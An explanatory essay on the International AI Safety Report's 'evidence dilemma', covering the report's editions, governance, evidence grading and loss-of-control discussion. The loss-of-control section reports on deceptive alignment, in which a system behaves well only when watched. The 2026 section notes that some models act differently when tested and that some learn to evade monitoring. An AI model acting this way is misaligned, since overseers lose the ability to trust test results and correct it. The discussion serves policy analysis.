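# The "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report

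## What is the International AI Safety Report?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 96 experts took part. The report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for a problem governments face when regulating AI. If they act on thin evidence, their rules may be ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may get it too late.

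The International AI Safety Report covers what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm could come from them, and what techniques exist for reducing that harm. It relies on published research and includes no new experiments. Thirty countries each nominated someone to advise on the text, as did the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A second full edition followed in February 2026.

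### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The series began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, attended along with the EU. They agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models at the time. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, describes a modest task for the experts, who would summarise the best existing research, point out where more was needed, and publish before the next summit. The UK commissioned Bengio, who had won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), to lead them.

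Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) was an interim report, finished in time for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed to it. The full report came out on 29 January 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It had grown from about 90 pages to about 230, excluding references. It added a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and notes in each area on evidence gaps and key challenges for policymakers.

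Part of the report was already out of date when it came out. It covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. In the less than eight weeks between that date and the report's publication, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It also did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to keep these results in mind when they read the risk assessments, and pointed out that nobody yet had evidence of what o3 could do outside tests. This was a small case of the evidence dilemma, because capability had jumped before there was evidence of what the jump meant for safety.

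Bengio and his colleagues responded to this pace with two shorter "Key Updates", published on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers new capabilities and what they mean for several risks. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and risk management, and describes an example directly relevant to the dilemma. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies chose to act early, without proof of danger, rather than wait for more evidence.

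The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It again came out in time for a summit, this time in India. The evidence dilemma was one of several key findings in the 2025 edition, but helping policymakers deal with it is the stated aim of the whole 2026 edition.

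No further Key Update or edition seems to have come out since. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates. A separate body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, took up the theme in a preliminary report released on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This short version of the dilemma leaves out the danger of acting too early.

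### Who wrote it, and who had the final say

Most of the 96 experts credited in the International AI Safety Report did not draft any of it. Its contributor list consists of Bengio, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and the 33 members of an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and the panel worked under rules that the UK government had published a year earlier in the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out what each group would do.

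Bengio chose the writers, who came mostly from universities and research institutes. Sören Mindermann was their scientific lead and Daniel Privitera was the lead writer. Bengio also chose the senior advisers to guide and support the writers. The advisers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Governments and international organisations chose the panel's members, who included both academics and officials. The American nominee, Saif Khan, came from the US Department of Commerce. Under the rules, the panel would meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts, but it could not block a passage.

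Outside organisations also commented on the text. They included charities and think tanks such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and RAND, and AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of the 2026 report but not the 2025 one. A secretariat collected the panel's comments, coordinated the edits, and advised Bengio on making the text suitable for policy readers. Its staff came from the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the British government, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works.

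The UK government rules gave Bengio final authority over the report's scope, choice of writers and content, down to the wording. If panel members disagreed, he and the secretariat would first look for a consensus, and he would decide if they found none. A panel member who still objected to the near-final version could have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report has a "Differing views" section at the back, but the table of contents of the January 2025 report lists no such section.

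Under the report's rules, no company or government could force a change to the content. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page on which Britain published the report, goes further and states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. Taken literally, this is too strong, since both commented on drafts and the writers adopted comments where they saw a need. The description in Bengio, that the writers "collectively had full discretion" over the content, doesn't quite fit the rules either, because they allowed one man to overrule the rest. The rules don't show how often he did so.

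PR Newswire's press release for the second Key Update described the report as "backed by" more than 30 countries and international organisations. Each of them nominated an adviser, but this does not mean that the governments accept the findings. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel of advisers for the 2026 edition "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or approach to regulation. A disclaimer in both editions adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or the governments that supported it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, slightly fewer than the first edition, and the United States is no longer among them.

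The process changed somewhat for that edition. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over as lead writers, and more than 100 experts contributed. Specialists outside the team read early chapter drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers and the reviewers from industry and civil society commented on a combined draft. As before, the writing team decided what to do with the comments.

### What it covers

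Both editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio defines a model as the mathematical core and a system as the finished product built around one or more models. For example, the ChatGPT app is a system that runs on the model GPT-4. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do many different tasks or if developers can adapt it to do them, even after someone has specialised it for a narrower job. A system counts as general-purpose if it contains a general-purpose model.

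The definition of general-purpose AI covers more than chatbots. AlphaFold-3, a structural biology model, qualifies because it can do a range of distinct tasks within that field. The definition excludes "narrow" AI, such as a program that only sorts job applications, though narrow AI can also do serious harm (the report mentions biased hiring and car crashes). General-purpose AI also differs from "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a future AI that would match or beat humans at nearly every mental task. The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose systems at least as capable as the best ones available when it was written, including stronger ones that might follow. For the first edition, that threshold was the level of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

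The writers put the risks of these systems into three classes:

- Malicious use is when someone sets out to do harm with AI, for example by imitating a relative's voice to get money out of a victim.
- Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. The most debated example is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
- Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, more than from what any one model does. An example is large-scale job loss as AI takes over many kinds of work.

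The classes group risks by where the harm comes from, so risks in the same class can differ in how good the evidence is, which matters more for the dilemma. Voice fraud and biological attacks, for example, both fall under malicious use. Voice fraud already has victims, so there is no need to wait for proof that it happens, although reliable statistics on its frequency are lacking. For biological attacks, an AI system in some experiments wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. But a real attempt would still have taken considerable expertise and resources, and much of the relevant research is classified. In January 2025, governments had to decide how much weight to give these experimental results.

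For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks are already causing harm, while others remain uncertain. The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It also cut the topics under systemic risks from six to two, keeping effects on jobs and adding human autonomy. Bengio writes in his foreword that they narrowed the scope because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower report would complement the work of the UN panel, which covers broader concerns.

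That seems a sensible division of labour, but it means that a larger share of the remaining topics is uncertain. The 2025 report described bias and privacy violations as well-established harms, and several such topics are now gone. Some of the dilemma's new prominence in 2026 would therefore probably have come even if the evidence on each risk had stayed the same.

### Two limits

The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies because the governments at Bletchley Park excluded policy and regulatory recommendations from its mandate. It does assess techniques that "regulators can require", such as tests before release, which gives readers a fair idea of what a government could do. It leaves open whether a government should do any of this, and at what level of evidence. Bengio leaves it to policymakers to choose how much caution to apply to risks that remain ambiguous.

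They also mention the benefits of AI only briefly. The first edition calls those benefits "vast" and outside its scope, but says that good policymaking has to consider benefits and risks together. The second edition also focuses on risks.

The report's omission of AI's benefits matters a good deal for the dilemma, because a government choosing between two possible mistakes would want to know how much it could lose from each. Suppose a country holds back a new AI system for a year over a danger that turns out not to exist. It loses whatever the system would have done in that time in hospitals, laboratories or ordinary businesses. The report contains a lot about what might go wrong if the country doesn't hold the system back, and almost nothing about the value of the lost year. The first edition also deliberately leaves out how different kinds of regulation might speed up or slow down the development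 and adoption of AI, so even the length of the delay would be a guess.

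## What does the report say the dilemma is?

A government facing the evidence dilemma has to choose between two possible mistakes. Bengio describes this choice in the 2025 report's key findings, its executive summary, and a section on the social obstacles to managing risk. He also applies it to the risk of loss of control.

According to the report's key findings, the dilemma arises because AI progress is fast and unpredictable. Policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an imminent advance before scientists have had much time to study it. They could adopt a pre-emptive measure, a rule or safeguard introduced before there is strong evidence that the risk is real or near, but it "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

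### The parts of the claim

The passage in the key findings is short, but it combines several claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others.

One claim is that AI capabilities can jump, and the 2025 report has good evidence that they have done so before. The best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, rose from 2% in October 2023 to 26% by the interim report of May 2024 and 42% by the completion of the full report that December. Bengio writes that progress in the coming years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. He doesn't predict more jumps, so the dilemma depends only on a jump being possible.

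The dilemma also requires a jump in capability to produce a jump in risk, which it doesn't always do. If laboratory work is the hard part of a biological attack, a model can do far better on a biology test without making an attack much easier. The executive summary therefore adds that some risks "emerge in leaps", and gives the example of students using AI to cheat. This can happen partly because companies can release software to everyone at once. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, so a fault in such a system could affect many people before anyone had studied it.

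The evidence also has to arrive later than the risk. In the executive summary, Bengio goes further than in the key findings and writes that while the evidence is incomplete, decision-makers can't be sure whether a risk will emerge, or even whether it already has. Part of the problem is the evaluation gap, which means that tests done before release don't reliably predict how a system behaves in real use. For example, OpenAI tested its model o1 before releasing it, but users still found ways around its safety training within days.

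The claim about acting early covers two mistakes. A measure can be ineffective, because it doesn't reduce a real danger, or unnecessary, because the danger never comes. A government would need different evidence to avoid each mistake. Research on the likelihood of a biological attack would help it avoid an unnecessary rule, but the government would also need research on safeguards to know whether the rule works. The executive summary mentions only unnecessary measures.

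The most extreme claim is that acting late may be impossible. The key findings support it only by mentioning sudden leaps in capability. The discussion of open-weight models elsewhere in the 2025 report gives a better example. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies. This is a strong reason to decide before release, but it has more to do with how a company releases a model than with how fast AI is improving. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still change it or switch it off. The executive summary is more cautious and says only that waiting could leave society vulnerable.

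The section on social obstacles repeats the key findings almost word for word. It cites no source for the dilemma, although it cites dozens of works on related points. Alongside the dilemma, it raises a separate problem, that a new rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. This could happen even if governments had perfect evidence, because passing laws is slow. The end of the section separately discusses information asymmetry, the difference between what AI developers know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know. The 2025 report does not yet present this asymmetry as a cause of the dilemma.

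### Loss of control

In 2025, Bengio applies the dilemma by name to only one risk, loss of control. Experts agreed that the AI systems of the time couldn't cause it, but disagreed widely about later ones. He argues that if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of advance work on technical safety problems and on governments' ability to test and oversee AI. Waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time for this work.

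The International AI Safety Report limits the argument to scenarios with two features, one of which is extremely rapid progress. The report considers AI unlikely to develop the necessary capabilities within several years without such progress, so governments would have more time to watch and learn.

The other is that "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning that an AI system appears, at least at first, to do what its overseers want. The report compares it to a dog that has been told off for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only when its owner is at home. This makes the dilemma worse, because more testing might produce more reassuring results while the danger grew. A government that waited for a warning early enough for a response to work might never get one.

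The argument against waiting is strongest in such scenarios, but nobody knew how likely they were. Researchers had mostly studied deceptive alignment in artificial settings, and the available experiments provided little evidence of how often it would arise in practice. Bengio also tells policymakers to weigh the downsides of each kind of preparation, and the chance that the risk never materialises.

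### The note on o3

Bengio used OpenAI's new model o3 to illustrate the dilemma in the note he added after the writing deadline. The note includes a chart of scores on four difficult tests of advanced mathematics, competition mathematics, abstract reasoning and software engineering. On some tests, o3 did better than many, but not all, human experts.

The note suggests that the jump came from inference scaling, a technique that lets a finished model use more computing power on each problem. Developers had mostly improved models by using more computing power to train them, but the results for o3 suggested that inference scaling could also produce progress. The technique is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that showed researchers were bringing the cost down. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

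Bengio was much less sure what o3 meant for safety. Earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of risks such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, so o3 might do the same, but it might also help people defend themselves. No available information could confirm or rule out a major new danger, and Bengio called finding out over the following "weeks and months" an urgent priority.

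The note says that the results underscore a key challenge the report identifies. It describes that challenge in nearly the same words as the key findings, but never uses the term "evidence dilemma". A dagger beside the dilemma in the key findings and the executive summary also refers readers to the note.

The o3 example illustrates the first half of the argument well, because capability rose before anyone knew the consequences. It doesn't illustrate the second half, because when he wrote the note, nobody had shown that o3 had caused any harm or that a government had lost anything by waiting.

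### Before the dilemma had a name

The interim report of May 2024 contains part of the idea but not the name. In it, Bengio wrote that regulation can struggle to keep pace with AI markets, and that gaps are very hard to fill afterwards because a fix may already be outdated when it arrives. He also wrote that a large risk of loss of control could require fundamental progress on technical problems, and that it was unclear whether this would take many years of preparation. The January 2025 version is firmer, saying that a substantial risk "will require substantial advance work".

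These 2024 passages warn about acting too late but not about acting too early. The later version is a dilemma because it includes both dangers. The interim report's conclusion even appeals to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is not a good reason to delay protecting people from serious harm. Bengio writes that this principle implies an urgent need to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The matching sentence in 2025 still refers to the urgent need but no longer mentions the principle.

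Another sentence changed in a similar direction. In the 2024 version, policymakers faced the challenge of making sure that the pace of AI development "remains manageable from a public safety perspective". In the 2025 version, the challenge was to create rules that are robust to technological change. The earlier wording suggests that governments might have to influence how fast AI develops, while the later wording only calls for rules that still work as the technology changes. The reports don't explain either edit, but together the edits moved the text away from precaution and towards a more even balance between acting and waiting.

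### What changed in 2026

The second edition keeps the name and the basic choice but changes the causes and both possible mistakes. The table compares the main statements of the idea.

| Edition | Cause | Danger of acting early | Danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Markets move faster than regulation | None given alongside it | Gaps in the rules are hard to fill afterwards |
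| Bengio, January 2025 | Pace and unpredictability of AI progress | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or it may be impossible to reduce the risk |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Gaps in scientific understanding, and information asymmetries | Measures may be ineffective or harmful, and may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable |

The new causes make the dilemma less dependent on sudden leaps in AI progress. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers can't reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, and that some models behave differently when they are being tested. Slower progress would give researchers more time to work on these problems, but it wouldn't solve them.

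Information asymmetries make part of the dilemma man-made. Developers know what data they trained a model on and what safety problems came up, but they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily find out by building their own version, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. So some of the missing evidence already exists, and a government could ask for it or require companies to hand it over.

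More disclosure would help only partly. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 had full access to their own models and still couldn't rule out the danger. Disclosure would have told governments about that uncertainty but wouldn't have removed it.

The 2026 edition isn't entirely consistent about what causes the dilemma. Its introduction, much like the 2025 edition, attributes it to capabilities advancing faster than evidence. The main text of the risk management chapter attributes it to gaps in science and information asymmetries, and says that market failures and weak institutions make it worse. The chapter's summary box seems to list all four as causes. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. For example, competition may lead companies to spend too little on safety even when the evidence is clear, and better evidence alone wouldn't fix that.

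The 2026 version also presents acting early as riskier. In the 2025 version, the worst result of a pre-emptive measure is that it achieves nothing, and some governments might accept that risk in return for possible protection. A measure that could do harm, as the 2026 version allows, is harder to justify. Bengio and colleagues also write in their executive summary of "entrenching" ineffective measures, which suggests that governments may struggle to get rid of them later. This weakens the case for acting now and correcting mistakes afterwards.

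The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives no example of a harmful or entrenched policy when it describes the dilemma, but other parts of the report suggest what one might look like. Some current rules use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models face extra requirements. Inference scaling, the technique behind o3, may make these thresholds less effective, because developers can now improve a model without using more computing power to train it. Safeguards can also backfire. Penalising a model for evading oversight sometimes produces a model that evades the monitoring instead of doing its job. This is a training method and not a law, but a government that required it too early could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

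The 2026 statements of the dilemma drop the word "unnecessary". In 2025, a pre-emptive measure could fail because the risk wasn't real, but the 2026 statements mention only that it could be the wrong measure. This leaves out the objection that a sceptic about AI risk would care about most. The warning about waiting is also milder, because the 2026 statements no longer say that delay could make it impossible to reduce a risk.

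Bengio and colleagues make addressing the dilemma the aim of the whole report, and they also use it to justify their narrower scope. They focus on emerging risks "because the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". This reasoning fits some of their topics better than others, because they write that there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the evidence for some future risks still comes from models, laboratory studies and theory.

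### The works behind the 2026 version

Unlike the 2025 edition, the second edition cites sources for the dilemma. There are six, in two groups of three.

The first group supports the statement that policymakers may face difficult decisions before the evidence is clear. It consists of *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell; *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (2025) by Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen; and *Understanding "Anticipatory Governance"* (2014) by David Guston. Casper was also a writer of both editions of the report.

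The second group supports the statement that waiting could leave society vulnerable. It includes the OECD's *Steering AI's Future* (2025), a 2024 article by Johanna Hautala and Toni Ahlqvist on how people who work with AI imagine its future, and *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (2025), which Robert Lempert and colleagues produced for RAND.

Four of the six have the word "anticipatory" in their titles. Anticipatory governance means trying to prepare for the effects of new technologies while it is still possible to steer them. The dilemma therefore draws on an older debate about technology in general, which the 2025 edition didn't mention when it introduced the term "evidence dilemma".

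Bengio and colleagues warn of "ineffective or even harmful interventions" in the sentence on acting early. They cite nothing for it, although the sentences before and after it have citations. The new and stronger claim about the drawbacks of early action therefore has the least visible support of any part of the dilemma.

### Does it tell governments to act early?

The dilemma is easy to read as an argument for early regulation, especially in the 2025 version, because being unable to stop a disaster sounds much worse than passing an unnecessary rule. The executive summary also says that preparation becomes more valuable the faster a risk emerges.

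Neither edition recommends that governments act early. Bengio describes the first as "not in any way prescriptive", and Bengio and colleagues say much the same in the conclusion of the second. In the section on loss of control, preparation means safety research and building the capacity to test and govern AI, which a government could pay for without restricting the release of AI.

The first edition comes close to a recommendation in its conclusion, where Bengio writes that countries urgently need to seek agreement with each other and devote resources to studying and reducing AI's risks. Someone who thinks strict rules would be premature could still agree with that.

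## How did the report grade its evidence?

A government facing the evidence dilemma needs to know how strong its evidence is. In the 2025 edition, Bengio describes evidence only in words, as "limited", "anecdotal", "growing" or "strong". He doesn't define these words or give a scale for comparing findings. He explains that scientists were still working towards a consensus on the risks of advanced AI, and that the report therefore takes no confident view in many cases.

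### Which sources counted

Bengio and his team accepted work that had not gone through peer review, the process in which other scientists check a paper before a journal publishes it. AI was developing too quickly for them to rely on journals alone. They committed to citing only high-quality sources, and the introduction gives six signs of one:

- It makes an original contribution that advances the field.
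- It engages thoroughly with earlier research and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically.
- It points out the limits of those methods.
- It has influenced other scientists.

These six criteria are sensible, but an author could meet most of them just by writing carefully. None concerns whether anyone else has repeated the result or whether the author has a financial interest in it. Bengio also doesn't state how many of the six a source must meet, so a reader can't check why a particular source was included.

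Some reference numbers carry an asterisk, which seems to mark work that AI companies published themselves. The references for OpenAI's tests of o1 and Google's tests of Gemini 1.5 have one. The journal article on AlphaFold-3 does not, although Google DeepMind helped create that model. The asterisk is useful because a company's own tests are often the only evidence about a new model, and the company has an interest in how the results look. But readers have to decide how much to discount these results.

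### Established harms and emerging risks

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into two groups in its key findings. Some harms are "already well established", including scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased output, unreliable answers and privacy violations. Evidence is "gradually emerging" for other risks, including large-scale job losses, hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

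The split roughly follows whether anyone has already suffered the harm, and it's a poor guide to how good the evidence is. Privacy violations are in the first group, the "well established" harms, yet the executive summary says researchers have found no evidence of widespread ones. Hacking is in the second group, although state-backed hackers were reportedly already using AI. "Well established" seems to mean only that a harm happens, even if it's rare or nobody has measured how common it is.

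The sections on individual risks are more informative, because most of them describe an evidence gap, a question without enough research to answer it. The section on manipulation of public opinion comes closest to grading a finding, with a chart of the stages between an intention to mislead the public and an effect on society. The evidence that AI can produce the fake material is strong, but evidence about the later stages is sparse. One review of 99 studies of fake news found that only eight had tried to measure its direct effects. Bengio adds that this reflects missing research and doesn't prove that such campaigns fail. A similar chart for biological weapons or cyberattacks would have helped, since those risks also depend on a series of steps.

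### Fake content

For fake content that harms individuals, the International AI Safety Report relies mostly on incidents and surveys. Criminals had used fake audio and video to persuade bank executives to transfer millions and to get smaller sums from people who thought they were helping a relative. In one British study, 43% of people aged 16 or over said they had seen at least one deepfake (fake audio or images of a real person) in the previous six months.

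The survey figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts people who believe they saw a deepfake, and people are bad at recognising deepfakes. In an experiment that mixed real and AI-generated videos of a public figure, a warning label raised the detection rate only from 10.7% to 21.6%. The survey also provides little information about how many people lost money or suffered abuse.

Bengio judges the scientific evidence on these uses to be limited because there are no reliable statistics. The harm can still be called "well established", since a few documented cases are enough to show that it happens. A government that waited for good statistics might wait a long time, because banks don't like to reveal that criminals have fooled them, and victims of fake sexual images may keep quiet out of embarrassment.

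### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is more varied. Bengio cites tests of models, a software competition, a discovery in real software and reports of what hackers were doing.

The tests showed rapid progress. On software from a US government competition, o1 found 79% of the security flaws without help, while GPT-4o, a model released four months earlier, had found 21%. Google also used an AI system to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the discovery led to a fix. State-backed groups had reportedly used AI to translate technical papers, research known flaws and write scripts. But no published system had broken into a real network on its own.

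Comparing the models with people was hard. In one set of tests, AI systems did about as well as humans who had around 35 minutes for each task. In another, models without guidance couldn't solve any challenge that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. The evidence gaps Bengio lists include a lack of human baselines, too few tests that cover a whole attack, and too little research on hackers who work with AI.

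He also explains why the scores could be too high or too low. A model may have seen the test problems, or even their solutions, during training, which would make it look more capable than it is. But testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, and most tests count a near miss as a failure, though a human hacker could easily complete the last step.

Bengio concludes that AI presents "growing but currently limited risks" in this area, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. He argues that attackers would gain the advantage if AI automated a kind of attack but not the defence against it, or if they could get the best models and some defenders couldn't. Hospitals, for example, have little money for security and may be slow to adopt AI defences. This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and resources, and has less data behind it than the claim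 that models were improving.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The International AI Safety Report cites no attack in which someone used AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Its evidence on this risk consists mainly of tests of what models know, along with the history of weapons programmes and research on AI tools for designing proteins and other molecules.

The most worrying results came from OpenAI's tests of o1. Expert judges 72% of the time preferred the model's plans for reproducing known biological threats to plans by people with PhDs. They also preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. On questions about releasing a biological weapon, GPT-4o answered 15% correctly and o1 answered 80% correctly. Earlier studies found that plans made with older models were no better than plans made with the internet alone.

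Nearly all of these newer results come from one document, in which OpenAI reported on its own model, o1. The company didn't test whether o1 would help novices. The model also scored well on simulated tasks involving mass production and delivery, but Bengio notes that the details of those tests weren't available, so it was unclear how well they captured the practical difficulties. This is weak evidence by the fourth of his six signs of quality, clear methods. He cites it anyway, with the caveat, and leaving it out would have been odd because these were the only public tests of the strongest model.

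The largest gap is between writing a plan and carrying it out. Nobody had published a test of how well novices do laboratory work with a model's help, and Bengio writes that there is "substantial debate" about how credible this risk is. Some state weapons programmes had failed at mass production and dispersal, despite having far more money and expertise than a lone attacker would. He concludes that AI was lowering some barriers but that its real-world impact remained unclear. He adds that rapid progress made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future.

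More public research would fill only some of this gap, because much of the relevant work is classified. Information about likely attackers and the technical problems that hold them back is also confidential, and the danger of the weapons often rules out direct tests. "Limited evidence" here therefore refers to public evidence. Officials with access to secret research might have considerably more evidence than the report could draw on, in which case part of the government's problem would be getting the right people to read what it already has.

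### The climate panel's method

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research for governments, has a formal system for grading its findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how it works.

Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the level of agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good research reach the same conclusion.

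Authors can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They do this when agreement is high and the evidence is robust and, where possible, when only one of these is true. If agreement is low and the evidence is limited, they report only the two ratings. The chapter must also include a "traceable account", which describes the evidence and reasoning behind the rating.

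Likelihood is a separate scale for findings that authors can express as a probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Authors should normally use these terms only when their confidence is high or very high. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, when they mean that they don't know. *Box 1.1, Figure 1* in the IPCC's sixth assessment shows the same basic steps.

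Two other pieces of advice from Mastrandrea and colleagues apply to the evidence dilemma. They warn that groups tend to settle on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. They also point out that authors can word a finding to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that the choice affects what readers notice. Bengio guards against a missed danger when he writes that large-scale biological risks are hard to rule out. He could have guarded against a false alarm by writing that no study shows a novice succeeding with AI's help, which fits the same evidence but would encourage a different response from a government.

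### A worked example

The table below illustrates the IPCC's method using the finding on biological weapons. Neither Bengio nor the IPCC assigned these ratings. The table divides the risk into three statements because Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to grade a finding separately from any finding it depends on.

| Statement | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models can write plans for known biological threats that experts often prefer to plans by people with PhDs | Limited: mainly one company's tests of its own model | Medium: the newest results agree, but studies of older models found no benefit over the internet | Low |
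| This help would let a novice do the laboratory work | Limited: no published tests | Low: substantial debate | None assigned |
| Making and releasing a weapon still takes considerable expertise and resources | Medium: failed state programmes and similar problems in developing medicines | High | Medium |

The first rating is debatable. Someone who trusts OpenAI's tests could choose medium confidence, and someone stricter might assign none. "Low" seems reasonable because one company produced the main results and the IPCC allows low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if authors explain them. A low rating means that the statement has weak support, not that it is probably false.

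None of the statements is enough to estimate the probability of an actual attack. That probability also depends on who wants to carry one out and what is stopping them, and governments keep that information secret.

The evidence had grown for the planning stage, but there was still almost none for the stage at which a plan turns into a weapon. The table shows this more clearly than Bengio's phrase "growing evidence" does.

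### Would a scale have helped?

Supporters of a scale could say it's strange that Bengio's argument about the dilemma depends on how strong the evidence is, yet he gives readers no consistent way to judge this. "Growing evidence" could mean one new test or twenty. With shared definitions, a minister could see that the evidence for AI-assisted hacking was stronger than the evidence for AI-assisted biological attacks, even though the key findings put both in the same group. Someone comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions could also see whether the evidence had improved or only the wording had changed. The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* gives transparency and consistency as the purpose of the IPCC's system.

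The objection is that a scale would make guesses look like measurements. Climate scientists have long records of temperature and several independent models of the same physical system. For many questions about AI in early 2025, researchers had a few tests of models that developers would soon replace. A rating from December 2024 might have been out of date by January, when Bengio added his note on o3. A government might also read "limited evidence" of biological risk as "low risk", even though the evidence was limited partly because some research was secret.

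The IPCC's rules allow for much of this objection. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign confidence when the processes behind a finding are poorly understood. Under that rule, AI researchers would often report only "limited evidence, low agreement". But the system hasn't removed differences in judgement even in climate science. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the three working groups favoured different measures, and one used only the verbal ratings of evidence and agreement.

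That group's approach seems to suit AI best. Likelihood terms would have implied knowledge that nobody had, and confidence levels would have worked for only some findings. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement, each with a short explanation, would have taken little work and required only modest claims. They would also have kept the report from using "well established" for both a harm that researchers have measured and one they have only seen happen.

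### What changed in 2026

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues still grade evidence in words. But they distinguish risks with "robust empirical evidence", such as fake content, from risks known from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This is closer to the IPCC's first step, because readers learn the type of evidence as well as whether there is any.

Of the three risks, cyberattacks changed the most, having been an emerging risk a year earlier. By 2026, there was more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real attacks. Much of it came from security analyses by AI companies, which are well placed to notice misuse because they can see how people use their products. But outsiders have little means of checking what these companies report or leave out.

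Bengio and colleagues write that the harms of fake content are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited, nearly the same conclusion as in 2025. "Robust" still describes the evidence that these harms exist, not the evidence of how large they are.

The main news on biological weapons was that developers had added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. A test that can't rule out a danger is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence of the danger than a test in which novices succeed. The edition also includes forecasts, but putting a number on an uncertain event doesn't by itself strengthen the evidence behind the forecast.

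### The UN panel's preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave no confidence or likelihood ratings for the findings in its preliminary report, published in July. The UN General Assembly had created the panel to document scientific consensus and disagreement. Its 40 members work in a personal capacity, and they describe the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point, but readers can't tell which points all of them supported.

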